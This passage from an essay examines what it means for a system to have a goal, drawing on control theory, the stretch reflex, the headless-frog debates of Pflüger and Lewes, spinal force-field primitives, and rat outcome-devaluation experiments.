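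This partly answers Okasha's complaint that the actual course of a process doesn't show which of its effects is the goal. On ordinary days the sensor and the room are at about the same temperature, so watching the thermostat would never show which of the two it holds steady. The candle shows this by making the temperatures differ. The test can't distinguish two variables that no available disturbance separates, and it can't be applied to a variable that nobody has thought of.

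The feedback test is also much easier to pass than Alexander's requirement that a system protect its goal from interference. If a visitor turns the dial from 20 to 15 degrees, the thermostat does nothing to prevent the change and then holds 15 as reliably as it held 20.

### The muscle and its setting

The stretch reflex, which produces the knee jerk, has the parts of a feedback loop. Suppose you are holding a tray with your elbows bent, and somebody puts a jug of water on it. Your forearms sink, which stretches the biceps. Muscle spindles detect the stretch, and the biceps contract harder. The jug's weight is the disturbance, the extra contraction is the output, and the length of the muscle is apparently the controlled variable.

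The brain can adjust the reference value. Each spindle contains small muscle fibres with their own motor neurons. When these fibres contract, they pull on the sensing part of the spindle, which then fires as if the whole muscle were too long. The reflex shortens the muscle until the firing dies down, so a signal to the spindles changes the length at which the reflex settles. If the reference value were fixed, the reflex would resist many voluntary movements. When you lower the tray, for example, the biceps have to lengthen without the reflex pulling them back.

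Vibrating a tendon makes the muscle's spindles, which sense stretch, fire as though the muscle were being stretched. The muscle often contracts in response, even though it was not too long. This suggests that the reflex controls the spindles' signal, which usually follows the muscle's length. If so, the best candidate for the endpoint of the knee jerk is something close to "the spindles stop firing".

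Physiologists generally find that the stretch reflex has a low gain. With a gain of 1, it would only halve the effect of the jug. The brain also doesn't usually leave a movement to the reflex, but activates the main muscle and the spindles' fibres together. Some physiologists have argued that the reflex regulates a muscle's stiffness, meaning how strongly the muscle resists being stretched, better than it regulates length. So we can be fairly confident that the reflex opposes stretching, but less confident about exactly which quantity it holds steady.

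The kick in the doctor's surgery carries the muscle past its earlier length because the tap is over before the leg starts to move. Any feedback loop with a delay responds badly to a disturbance that ends before the response begins, so the overshoot doesn't show that the reflex fails to control muscle length. Similarly, if you held a match under a thermostat for a moment, the heater might switch off just as the sensor was cooling down again. A slow, lasting load would be a better test of what the reflex controls than a hammer tap.

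On this view, the stretch reflex can have a goal that it did not set. The person wants to keep the water in the jug, and the reflex serves that goal by keeping a spindle signal near a value that the brain sets. This description does not confuse the part with the whole, because it attributes different goals to the reflex and the person.

Powers thought that whole nervous systems work this way, with the outputs of higher loops setting the reference values of lower ones. A rat's hunger might belong to a high loop, and the position of its paw on a lever to a lower one. Richard supposed that the reference values at the top are hard-wired and the outputs at the bottom go mainly to muscles.

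The arrangement complicates a distinction that both Yin and Cziko draw between organisms and machines. They point out that a thermostat's user sets its reference value, whereas an organism's reference values come from inside it. A passenger can ask a taxi driver to slow down but has no button that makes him do so. The reference value of the stretch reflex comes from inside the person but from outside the reflex. If having a goal of one's own means setting it, the driver has one, but his reflexes and the cruise control do not, because their reference values are set from outside them.

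Yin extends the analysis to the frog with a severed spinal cord that wipes acid off its skin. He suggests that the frog's reference value for acid is close to zero, so even a little acid produces an error and then a wipe. Because the reference value never seems to change, the wiping looks like a simple response to a stimulus. If Yin is right that the acid disturbs a controlled variable, the frog should keep wiping, or wipe differently, when the acid stays on its skin.

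### Does the robot control anything?

Alexander told Richard that Richard's introduction to control theory, which described complex behaviour without representations, had helped him work out the idea behind his essay. But they drew opposite conclusions about the robot. Richard held that its controlled variable is the number of blue objects and its reference value is zero. A blue object creates an error, which the robot reduces by firing its laser. If lasers couldn't harm the blue objects, he thought the robot would still be a control system, but the disturbances would be too large for it to correct.

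Alexander objected that the robot's program contained no variable for the number of blue objects, and that it was plainly a stimulus followed by a response. Richard replied that a thermostat looks the same on a workbench, where we can warm or cool the sensor as we like and watch the switch open and close. Once the thermostat is in a room with a heater, its own output affects the sensor's temperature, so we can no longer set that temperature freely. He argued that the robot is likewise a control system because it is in surroundings where shooting blue objects destroys them.

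Powers's test counts against Richard's choice of variable. With the colour-inverting lens on its camera, the robot leaves blue objects alone, so it doesn't oppose a rise in their number. A better candidate, which another commenter proposed on Richard's behalf, is the amount of blue the robot perceives. Like the candle in the thermostat example, the lens separates what the system senses from what observers thought it was controlling.

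Alexander answered that a robot whose goal was to minimize its perception of blue would shoot its own camera once and then stay still. But a control system need not reduce its error in the most efficient way. The most efficient way to keep a thermostat's sensor at 20 degrees might be to tape a tiny heater to it. The thermostat doesn't do this, yet we still say it controls the sensor's temperature.

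Whether the robot controls even perceived blue depends on details the essay leaves vague. The thermostat keeps heating for as long as the error lasts, whereas the robot fires and then moves on. If the camera's next sweep takes in the same object, the result of one shot affects whether the robot fires again, so the loop is closed. If the robot has already rolled past, the blue disappears from view whether or not the laser worked. The commenter who proposed perceived blue had a similar doubt, since the program was to scan and shoot, not to notice too much blue and get rid of it. We could test this by replacing the laser with a harmless lamp and measuring how much more blue the camera registers. If there is hardly any increase, the robot isn't controlling perceived blue.

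It is also hard to say where the system ends. Yin places the sensor, the comparison and the output inside the control system, but the output affects the input through the environment. Negative feedback is therefore a property of the device and its surroundings together. If lasers made blue things grow, the same robot would increase its own error with every shot.

Some people will find it odd that a robot could lose its goal without any change inside it. Richard avoided this result by describing what the robot does "in the environment it is designed to operate in". This restriction is reasonable, but it relies on the designer's intentions to identify the right environment. For a reflex, we would have to rely on its evolutionary history. Richard was right that the designer's goal and the robot's are different, but on his account we may need to know the designer's goal to identify the robot's.

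### Marbles, torpedoes and fields

A common objection is that this view attributes goals to far too many things. It seems to imply that a marble has a goal when it rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, and many people would deny that even a thermostat has one.

Control theorists can attribute a goal to the thermostat but not to the marble in a bowl, because the marble has no sensor and no reference value that anyone could change separately. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early summary of the cybernetic view, treats the circuits in animals and machines as carrying information and regards their energy as irrelevant. No such information circulates in the bowl. If we push steadily on the marble, it comes to rest on the slope where the forces balance.

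A critic could answer that physical laws also determine where the room's temperature settles, once we include the heater. Ernest Nagel, who denied that the knee jerk has a goal, required that the quantities that offset each other be independent, which separates the room from the marble. An electrician can cut the thermostat's wire and leave the heater off in a cold room, so the room's temperature does not by itself fix the heater's output, whereas the marble's position on the slope does fix the force that pulls it back. This difference seems real, but it doesn't explain why independence should matter so much to having a goal.

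McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, look for the difference in a larger structure. They start from two features of goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is returning to a path towards the goal after being knocked off it, and plasticity is being able to start towards the goal from many places. A bacterium moving towards food constantly goes off course but recovers as long as it stays in the region where the concentration of food rises, whereas a thrown ball deflected by the wind doesn't recover its path.

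In McShea and Babcock's field theory, something big surrounds the goal-directed thing and guides it wherever it goes. The sound of a ship guides a homing torpedo. A dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line, away from other beetles that might steal it. McShea and Babcock accept that the beetle and the torpedo have internal mechanisms, but argue that these alone have no information about where to go. They therefore give the surroundings an even larger role than Richard did.

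The marble is still a problem for McShea and Babcock, because it returns to the bottom of the bowl after a push, reaches the bottom from any starting point in the bowl, and is surrounded by gravity and the bowl throughout. They reject the assumption that a system either has purpose or lacks it entirely, so they could say that the marble has a very small amount. That reply is consistent, but it won't satisfy anyone who offered the marble as a clear case of having no goal. It is also hard to find a field for the stretch reflex. A signal from the brain sets the reflex's reference value, but the signal doesn't surround the muscle as a food gradient surrounds a bacterium.

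### Norms and survival

Two accounts from 2025 add conditions that neither the marble nor the thermostat seems to meet. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that goal-directed activity must be able to go wrong, for example by coming too late or happening when it shouldn't. They tie the standards for going wrong to how well a living thing gets on in its environment, and they don't require intentions or consciousness.

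Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect an injury only indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a damaged blood vessel exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker for the injury. Clots sometimes form when they shouldn't and block an artery, or fail to form when they should, causing dangerous bleeding. A marble's motion can't go wrong in this way, because there is no place where the marble ought to have stopped.

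On this account, reflexes readily count as goal-directed. If clotting can be goal-directed, so can an activity that involves only part of an organism. We could treat the sudden stretch of a muscle as a marker for a stumble or an unexpected load. The knee jerk in a medical exam would then be a mistake that the doctor causes on purpose by stretching the muscle without a stumble or load. A thermostat beside a candle also goes wrong, but only by the standard of the person who wanted a warm room.

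However, Hill and colleagues distinguish being goal-directed from having a goal, and they try to describe goal-directedness without settling whether it requires having a goal. So their account supports calling the stretch reflex goal-directed, but it doesn't establish that the reflex has a goal of its own.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require more than feedback that holds a quantity steady. They ground goals in how a living system maintains itself, including its organised network of ways of sensing and moving. They compare a single habit to a riverbed, which flowing water deepens and which then channels more water. Such a habit maintains itself, but they think it resembles a parasite more than a subject. On their account, standards for behaviour in the full sense appear only when many habits depend on one another.

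They set three minimal requirements. The system must start an action in relation to a goal. While acting, it must compensate for disturbances or try another strategy. It must end the action in a way that makes sense given the goal, whether by registering success and moving on, persisting, or giving up coherently. The stretch reflex compensates for disturbances, and its response fades as the error does. But it has no other strategy to try, and it can't give up when something else becomes more important. On its own, it looks more like the single habit than the network.

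A homing torpedo follows a ship through every turn but destroys itself when it succeeds, so its pursuit is hard to see as a form of self-maintenance. If we deny it a goal because it fails these conditions, we still need a term for what distinguishes it from a torpedo that travels in a straight line. Feedback explains the difference, and "controlled variable" is probably a good enough term for it. Norms and self-maintenance may be more useful for explaining why anything matters to an organism.

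### Beyond motor tasks

Powers wanted perceptual control theory to explain much more than muscles and joysticks. In the 2011 discussion, Alexander complained that every example of the theory he had found was a simple motor task. He could guess how it might explain voting or taking more heroin, but the explanations seemed contrived to him. The only reputable study he knew of on such complex behavior claimed to have found evidence against the theory. He also distrusted its supporters' claim that statistical tests are useless for studying living control systems.

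He gave Richard the harder case of addiction. An animal may have no desire for heroin until somebody exposes it to the drug, and may then prefer heroin to food or water. A theory of goals as reference values needs to explain where this new value came from, and saying that the animal now controls its level of heroin only describes the change.

Another commenter said he had seen no experimental evidence for the theory as an account of thought. He had examined a paper by Richard Marken, one of the theory's supporters, and considered its mathematics worthless. A commenter who had defended the theory agreed with him about the paper. The critic also suspected that therapists who use the theory succeed because it is vague enough to justify whatever they already believe about a client.

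The same defender replied that the theory makes predictions about anatomy. Higher loops should be wired to set the reference values of lower ones, but not the reverse, and they should measure their variables over longer periods. As a rat gets hungrier, for instance, it should become more willing to press a lever for food despite an electric shock. But many other theories predict this too, so the wiring would be stronger evidence.

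These comments were informal, and better evidence may have appeared since. Even if the doubts are right, they affect the claim that all behaviour is control much more than the analysis of a particular loop. For example, the stretch reflex would still oppose the weight of the jug even if Powers were wrong about why people vote.

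## The headless frog and the flexibility of spinal reflexes

On the textbook account, the stretch reflex can resist a load on the arm only by contracting the muscle that the load has stretched. People, however, usually have several ways to get what they want. Someone whose right hand is full opens a door with her left hand or pushes it with her hip. Because she switches so readily, we conclude that she wants the door open and doesn't merely tend to push with her right hand.

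This suggests another test for having a goal. We find out which result a system usually brings about, block the usual means, and see whether the system gets the same result another way. This test is harder to pass than Powers's test for a controlled variable, which a system can pass with a single kind of output. A thermostat has no other way to warm the room if its heater breaks down. The blue-shooting robot would go on aiming a broken laser at blue things. If a doctor holds the patient's shin still while tapping the tendon, the quadriceps pulls against the doctor's hand and no other movement replaces the kick. But a rat with a bandaged paw would presumably press the lever with the other one.

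In the nineteenth century the test caused a long quarrel, because an animal without a brain seemed to pass it.

### A second leg

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger argued in *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere* that the spinal cord has functions that other physiologists assigned to the brain alone. His most famous experiment used decapitated frogs. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) sets out the steps of the experiment as later textbooks taught them.

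The experimenter hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away, and the experimenter notes which foot it uses. He washes the frog, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies acid to the thigh again. The frog typically wipes with the other foot or, if a surface is within reach, rubs its thigh against that, rather than just waving the stump about.

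Pflüger cut off the frogs' heads. Later physiologists more often pithed them, destroying the brain with a needle and leaving the spinal cord in place. Some early reports didn't specify how much of the brain the experimenter had destroyed, so the remaining part might have contributed to the frogs' responses. William Rutherford largely removed that doubt in 1871 by reporting that the frog still finds another way to wipe when the cut lies below the medulla oblongata, the lowest part of the brain.

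George Paton, a doctor, had seen something similar before Pflüger. In *On the Perceptive Power of the Spinal Chord* (1846), he described removing a frog's brain and gripping one of its front toes with forceps. The frog tried to pull the foot away. When Paton held on, it brought its hind foot forward and planted it against the forceps, while turning its body in the opposite direction.

Twelve years later, in *Experiments in Reference to Section II. of a Paper*, Paton reported touching two more brainless frogs with a needle. When he touched a frog's back or flank, it usually brought up the hind foot on the same side. When he touched one frog's right foreleg, it first drew the leg back. When he kept irritating the leg, it moved its right hind leg forward and passed its toes over the spot. If he left the needle on the other frog's skin, it pushed the needle away, sometimes with force.

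These reports describe only a few animals, and Paton doesn't count how often the frogs failed. One of his trials from 1846 also leaves it unclear whether a frog changed its method because its escape was blocked. He touched the frog near its rear end and it crawled forward. He then surrounded it with objects so that it couldn't crawl away, irritated its back, and saw it push the instrument off with its foot. But he had also moved the irritation to a different spot, and his other frogs pushed instruments off their backs when nothing blocked their way.

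Paton also sometimes saw a frog scratch the spot shortly after he had taken the needle away. This poses a problem for the idea that the frog is trying to get rid of an irritant. Perhaps the skin still itched, or at least still sent signals to the spinal cord. But the frog would also scratch if the reflex simply outlasted its trigger.

Movements that look purposeful can also have a cruder explanation. Engelhardt (1841), in *The Foreign Journals*, described pushing a wire slowly down the spinal canal of a headless frog. The frog drew up its thighs and pressed its feet against the wire, as if it meant to remove it. When the wire reached about the middle of the spine, the legs suddenly thrust away from the body. The wire was still there, so the new movement made no sense as an attempt to remove it. The wire probably irritated nerve tissue that bends the legs and then, lower down, tissue that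 straightens them.

Pflüger's experiment is much harder to explain in this way. The acid stays in the same place on the skin, but a different leg reaches it with a different movement.

### A trained cord or a conscious one

Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces consciousness, as the brain does. We could take him to argue that the frog acts with a purpose, because it finds a new means to its end, and that anything that acts with a purpose is conscious. But he rejects part of that reasoning in the preface to his book. He complains that earlier defenders of the view that the spinal cord can feel relied on how well a headless animal's movements suit their purpose, when a process without consciousness might suit its purpose perfectly. He is equally critical of their opponents for taking the regularity of the movements as a sign that consciousness played no part, since nobody had shown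 that conscious activity doesn't follow laws as well.

He also accepted the strange consequence that cutting the spinal cord can divide consciousness. He wrote that a kitten with a severed cord has two "souls". The front part cries, runs, bites and scratches. The rear part, in his view, feels, wills and moves just as voluntarily, although it does almost nothing until something stimulates it.

Pflüger's main target was the English doctor Marshall Hall, who held that reflexes involve neither sensation nor will. Wible, in *A Letter on the Physiological Doctrines of Marshall Hall, M. D* (1853), describes Hall cutting off a frog's head in front of a group of doctors in Louisville, Kentucky. The body was completely still within a minute or two. Hall asked whether a frog that could still feel and move voluntarily would lie so quietly after such an injury, and the doctors agreed that it wouldn't.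 At most, this shows that the headless frog doesn't start moving on its own, but it can't show what kind of process begins when acid touches the skin.

The philosopher Rudolf Lotze offered a mechanical explanation of Pflüger's result. He suggested that while the frog still had its brain, experience had trained complicated reflexes into its nervous system, and these remained after the brain was removed. They look purposeful because they are complex, but each one runs mechanically.

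Klein doubts this reply because brainless frogs solve problems that they can hardly have met before. If an experimenter lays the frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises the other leg into the same odd position and wipes. This is strong evidence against a stock of memorised movements, but weaker evidence against a mechanism that uses a general rule. Such a mechanism can handle unfamiliar cases, as a thermostat does when the weather is unlike any before.

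George Henry Lewes, an English critic and philosopher, was Pflüger's most capable supporter. He repeated the experiments and added his own. In one, he cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down its back. When he irritated the front half, the front legs crawled and dragged the hind legs. When he put acid on the rear half, the hind legs tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if the hind legs' stillness in the first case proves that they have lost all voluntary power, the front legs' stillness in the second proves the same about them. He concluded that each segment of the cord has its own centre of will.

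Lewes generalised this into a dilemma. He thought he could find in a headless frog any outward sign of sensation and will that we chose. We must then either accept that the headless frog feels and wills or admit that we have no evidence that intact animals do.

Friedrich Goltz's experiments, published in 1869, made the frogs look even more capable. One frog swam upwards and met an upturned jar that Goltz had put in its path. It swam back down until it was clear of the jar, then rose to the surface. Another, without its cerebral hemispheres (the large upper part of the brain), hopped towards a window when Goltz irritated its hind legs. It went round a barrier in its way, and took another route when he moved the barrier.

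These are better examples of changing means than the second leg, but they are weaker evidence about the spinal cord. The frog at the window still had the rest of its brain. The biologist Thomas Huxley wrote in an 1870 summary that a frog without hemispheres can see, jump and swim, but only when something prompts it. It loses its fine balance if the experimenter also removes the optic lobes, and it can't jump without the cerebellum. A frog with its cord cut below the medulla can't even turn over from its back. So the frog under the jar very probably had much more than a spinal cord, and we can't combine Goltz's results with Pflüger's as if they came from the same animal.

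### Why more experiments did not settle the quarrel

By 1874 Huxley had accepted that brainless frogs act purposively, but his conclusion was the opposite of Lewes's. If a frog can act this way without consciousness, he argued, then consciousness may not influence what intact animals, including people, do either. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting the machinery.

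Huxley also had evidence that the brain is the only organ of consciousness, since people lose consciousness after serious injuries to the front of the brain. Lewes answered that this doesn't show where consciousness is located. Destroying the medulla stops an animal's breathing, but the animal also needs lungs to breathe. Huxley's evidence also didn't rule out a separate consciousness in the spinal cord, which would have no way to communicate with the brain. Huxley conceded that logic alone couldn't refute this suggestion, but dismissed it because nobody could ever observe such a consciousness.

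Klein points out that physiologists agreed fairly easily about which cut removes which ability, but not about consciousness, because each side brought its own assumption to the results. Anyone who accepts a change of means as a sign of consciousness must say that the headless frog is conscious, while someone who accepts no behavioural sign can deny it, and no further experiment on frogs will force either of them to change their minds. William James made much the same complaint at the time, observing that one can argue from the cord up to the brain or from the brain down to the cord.

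In Klein's account, the mechanical view won because it led to productive research. By 1911 the physiologist Walter Cannon could give students instructions for Pflüger's experiment and simply tell them that purposive movements need not be intended. His explanation was close to Lotze's theory of earlier training, and he offered no new evidence for it.

Klein also suggests that the two positions were conventions and not claims that could be true or false. This is harder to accept. There may be a fact about whether a frog's spinal cord feels the acid even though nobody could find out. But he is right that the experiments didn't show whether it does.

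Experiments on the headless frog can tell us more about goals than about feelings. The two seem able to occur separately, since a paralysed patient may feel an itch and be unable to do anything about it, while a homing torpedo follows a ship and presumably feels nothing. Some people, like Alexander, use "goal" only for conscious and reflective aims, so for them the question of whether the frog has goals is linked by definition to whether it is conscious. For everyone else, whether the frog's movements are directed at removing the acid depends on what controls them. An experimenter can investigate this by moving a leg, blocking its path or cutting a nerve, without first deciding whether the frog feels anything.

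### How the spinal cord aims

Modern physiologists have studied that question in spinal frogs, whose spinal cords are disconnected from their brains. To wipe off an irritant, a frog needs more than its location on the skin, because a patch of skin on the foreleg is in one place when the leg is stretched out and in another when it is tucked in. If each patch of skin triggered its own fixed movement, the hind foot would often miss. In 1980 Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman reported that a spinal frog adjusts its wipe to the position of its limbs. Later recordings in leopard frogs and bullfrogs showed that spinal frogs can successfully wipe almost any part of the body or legs.

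To wipe accurately, the cord also needs sensory signals about the position of the leg that does the wiping. *Afferent Roles in Hindlimb Wipe-Reflex Trajectories* (2000) tested this in 45 spinal frogs that wiped one hind leg with the other. Experimenters cut the nerve roots that carry sensory signals from the wiping leg into the cord. The leg could still move, but it set off in a different direction, followed a more curved path, and overshot and missed.

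Other animals whose spinal cord has no working connection to the brain also choose among movements. *Three forms of the scratch reflex in the spinal turtle* describes three kinds of scratch, each for a different region of the body. In each kind, the knee straightens at a different point in the hip's swing. Only a narrow transition zone separates the region for one kind of scratch from the region for another.

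To find out how the spinal cord produces so many movements, experimenters stimulated points in the cords of frogs with weak electric currents. They held the leg in a range of positions and measured the force at the ankle in each. A map of the size and direction of the force at every position is called a force field. Stimulating many points produced only a few types of field. Giszter (2015), in *Spinal primitives and intra-spinal micro-stimulation (ISMS) based prostheses*, reviews tests in which experimenters stimulated two points together. In 80 to 85% of these tests, the two fields added. For example, if one point produces a force of 3 units forwards at a certain ankle position and the other produces a force of 4 units sideways, together they produce a diagonal force of 5 units. In the remaining tests, one field completely overrode the other.

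Electric currents might make the spinal cord do things it never does naturally, so Kargo and Giszter (2000), in *Rapid Correction of Aimed Movements by Summation of Force-Field Primitives*, looked for the same addition of force fields in real wipes. They put an obstacle in the path of the wiping leg. When the foot struck it, the frog corrected the movement partway through to get around it. They found that the correction was another force field added to those already producing the wipe. Its strength varied, but it always lasted about the same time.

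Alessandro, Delis and colleagues (2013), in *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics*, give a general formula for schemes of this kind. Let u(t) be the list of how active each muscle is at time t. For a movement made of three pulses, as a frog's wipe appears to be,

u(t) = A₁φ(t − τ₁)w₁ + A₂φ(t − τ₂)w₂ + A₃φ(t − τ₃)w₃

Each w stands for a group of muscles that always act in the same proportions, φ is the fixed shape of a pulse, A is the strength of each pulse, and τ is the time it begins. The cord aims the leg by changing the strengths and timing of the pulses, and it corrects the movement by adding another pulse to the sum. If each of the three pulses could have ten different strengths, there would be a thousand possible wipes without any change in timing.

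Giszter reports that attempts to break up these units failed. When experimenters vibrated individual muscles to stimulate their spindles, the pulses grew or shifted in time but stayed whole, and sometimes a frog left one out. A computer model built from the same few muscle groups and pulses reproduced the path of the wipe quite accurately.

This makes Lotze's side of the dispute more plausible, although the details differ from his. The frog with one leg held in the air doesn't need to have practised the wipe, and we don't have to suppose that its spinal cord works out a new plan. It needs a few muscle groups and a way of setting how strongly each one contracts, based on the positions of the legs and the irritant.

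### Human reflexes that follow the hand

Eckert and Riley found that the withdrawal reflex in the human arm hardly changed with the angle of the joints. The human stretch reflex seems more adaptable, at least at the elbow and wrist.

In an experiment published in 2019, 25 people gripped the handle of a robotic frame and held one hand at a target. The robot bent the elbow, which stretched the triceps, the muscle at the back of the upper arm. At the same moment it bent the wrist, straightened it or left it alone. The experimenters arranged the pushes so that the hand moved furthest from the target when the elbow bent least. The triceps responded most when the hand had moved furthest, even though the muscle had stretched least. When it stretched most, its activity fell below the starting level. A reflex that controlled the length of the triceps would have produced the largest response when the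 elbow bent most. The responses came 25 to 50 milliseconds after the push, too early for a signal to have travelled to the brain's outer layer and back.

A fixed connection from the wrist muscles to the triceps could explain this result, so the experimenters had another 15 people hold the handle with the thumb up and then with the thumb down. Turning the arm over changes which wrist movements take the hand further from the target. The triceps responses also reversed, so that they would bring the hand back.

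So the reflex seems able to hold the hand in place by using the elbow to compensate when the wrist moves. In this task the controlled variable is closer to the position of the hand than to the length of one muscle. But when the experimenters loaded the wrist in a way that made the spindles in the muscles that straighten it less active, the triceps went back to responding to its own stretch. Earlier studies of the shoulder and elbow found that each joint's spinal reflex responded only to local stretch, even when information from the other joint would have helped. The circuit apparently combines signals from particular muscles, and this usually produces a response that helps keep the hand in place.

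In *Spinal stretch reflexes support efficient control of reaching*, Weiler, Gribble and Pruszynski (2021) extended the work from holding still to reaching. They found that the spinal response varied with the hand's distance from the target of the reach rather than with the stretch of the triceps. *The triceps' spinal stretch reflex can be modulated to support reaching*, a conference abstract, describes the same result.

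The spinal response does not appear to depend on what the person is trying to do. In another part of the 2019 work, the experimenters asked 15 people to return the hand to the target in some trials and not to resist the push in others. The instruction made no difference to the spinal response, but it did change the response between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the push, which includes signals that have passed through the brain.

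Responses in that later period also adapt to the surroundings. *Spatial mapping of posture-dependent resistance to passive displacement of the hypertonic arm* (2023) describes an earlier study by Trumbower and colleagues, in which a robot moved people's elbows by 5 degrees while they pushed gently against it. In people who had not had a stroke, the later response grew when the robot yielded easily, as if to make up for the lack of support. In stroke survivors, it did not grow in either arm, which suggests the adjustment depends on the brain.

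The brain can also influence the early response if it acts in advance. *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation* (2021) reports that the sensitivity of a muscle's spindles changes while a person prepares to reach, depending on which target the experimenter has indicated. The arm's stretch reflexes change as well. The reflex suits the person's goal because the brain has already adjusted the spindles.

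### Does a small repertoire rule out a goal?

One might say that Giszter and Kargo have shown that the frog has no purpose, because when it appears to find a new path round an obstacle, it only adds another standard pulse to three that were already running.

However, the small number of pulses can't be the reason to deny that the frog has a goal. A pianist has only 88 keys but may still be trying to play a particular tune. Physiologists have found evidence of similar muscle groups in cats, monkeys and people, including in walking and grasping. If movements built from fixed parts couldn't have goals, much of what people do on purpose wouldn't have a goal either. As Alessandro and colleagues point out, a small set of muscle groups restricts which movements are possible. This limits the results a frog can reach, but doesn't settle whether any of them is its goal.

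How the cord selects the parts matters more. Two explanations could account for why the frog uses its other leg after the amputation. The acid may excite the wiping circuit of the nearest leg first, with the excitation spreading to the other side if the irritation continues. Or something in the cord may represent the acid's removal and select a movement likely to achieve it. Both explanations predict that the second leg will wipe. Spreading excitation also fits Paton's frog, which withdrew its foreleg, and brought up a hind foot only when the needle stayed where it was.

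Even on the simpler explanation, the frog is more than a machine that fires at blue. A successful wipe removes the acid, which ends the irritation and the wiping. If the wipe fails, the irritation continues and the frog tries something else. On Yin's account, we would expect this if acid on the skin is a controlled variable. The frog also has the second strategy that Barandiaran and Rama require and the stretch reflex lacked. And it is much easier to describe the wipe as "the foot goes to the irritated spot" than to list a separate movement for every spot and every position of the legs. That is a good reason to treat a clean patch of skin as the endpoint of the reflex.

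Still, having a second method isn't enough for a represented goal. A hospital's backup generator starts when the mains fails, but that doesn't mean the power supply has the goal of keeping the lights on. An engineer installed the backup, and natural selection could have given the frog one too. A second method isn't necessary either. A patient who can move only her eyelids may have only one way to call a nurse, even if she wants to very much. The test works best when the alternatives are too varied to have been built in beforehand. Goltz's frogs come closer to meeting this condition than Pflüger's, but they had more of their brains.

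A better experiment on the spinal frog would make each wipe worsen the irritation, for example by coating the wiping foot with acid. A frog that selects its movements by their results should then stop wiping and do something else, if its spinal cord can learn. If irritation merely triggers wiping, the frog should wipe more and more. None of the experiments described here separates these possibilities, because wiping was the right response in all of them.

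Experimenters can also make the food worthless to a rat and see whether it still presses the lever. This test is difficult to run on the frog because the acid both triggers the wipe and makes it useful, so removing the reason for wiping usually removes the trigger too.

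## Testing whether an animal acts for an outcome

A rat with an intact brain is easier to test than the frog. A food pellet doesn't make a rat press a lever until the rat has learned that pressing produces pellets. An experimenter can therefore take away the rat's reason for pressing while leaving the lever, the box and everything else that might trigger a press unchanged.

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine did most to develop the definition of goal-directed action used in the study of animal learning. They define an action as goal-directed if it depends on the animal knowing that the action causes an outcome and currently valuing that outcome. Okasha sets out Dickinson's version as two criteria. The action must be sensitive to whether the outcome is a goal for the animal now (the goal criterion) and to the causal relation between the action and the outcome (the instrumental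 criterion). An action that meets both seems to be guided by a represented goal.

Neither criterion depends on how clever the behaviour looks. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which seem to survey the ground before they set out, then make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments suggest that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines, without planning. A rat pressing a lever looks much less impressive, but it may be acting for an outcome while the spider is not.

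### Making the food worthless

The main test of the goal criterion is outcome devaluation. The experimenter first trains hungry rats to press a lever for pellets. Then, with no lever available, the rats eat some pellets and receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After a few such pairings, they refuse the pellets. A control group usually gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, so it still likes the pellets. Finally, both groups get the lever back, but pressing it delivers nothing. If the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, they must have known what pressing was for, since pressing itself never made them ill.

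Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two founding experiments of this kind, with a stricter control. All the rats ate two foods, one they earned by pressing a lever and one they received regardless of what they did. The foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated strictly within each session in the second. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

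This result was a problem for the view that Edward Thorndike's law of effect fully explains such learning. According to that law, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the response that came before the reward. The pellet would have no further role after strengthening the connection, so a later illness, away from the lever, shouldn't affect pressing.

Other versions of the test use fullness instead of illness. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a typical one, in which rats learn to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution, then eat as much as they want of one of these. When both levers are available and neither delivers anything, the rats press more on the lever for the food they haven't just eaten. A rat that was merely sleepy or unwell would have no reason to prefer either lever. The method also works in mice with their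 heads held in place. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, published in 2026, mice with limited training drank one flavour of liquid food for 45 minutes before the test. They pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking a different one.

### Planning and stored values

Suppose every lever press produces a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat. A system that plans multiplies the chance of getting a pellet by the pellet's current value, so pressing scores 1 × 1 = 1. After the illness, a pellet is worth 0, so pressing scores 1 × 0 = 0. The planner stops pressing, even though pressing has never led to a bad result.

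Another system might store a single value for pressing, learned from past rewards. That value is also 1, but it carries no information about the rewards being pellets. When the pellets lose their value, the stored number stays at 1 and the system keeps pressing. Researchers who study learning from rewards call the first system model-based and the second model-free.

The stored value can still change with experience, which is why experimenters withhold the food during the test. Suppose that each press moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the reward that follows:

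new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

If the lever kept delivering pellets, the value would stay at 1 for a control rat, which still likes them. For a rat with the aversion, each pellet would be a reward of 0, so the value would fall to 0.9 after one press, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. That rat would soon press less than the control without ever having known what pressing produced. If no pellets arrive, the value falls to about 0.35 after ten presses in both groups. A stored value therefore produces no difference between the groups, so any difference must come from what the rats already knew.

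*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports a simulation in which the poisoned food is worth −1 instead of 0. A planner would then have a reason to avoid pressing, rather than just no reason to press.

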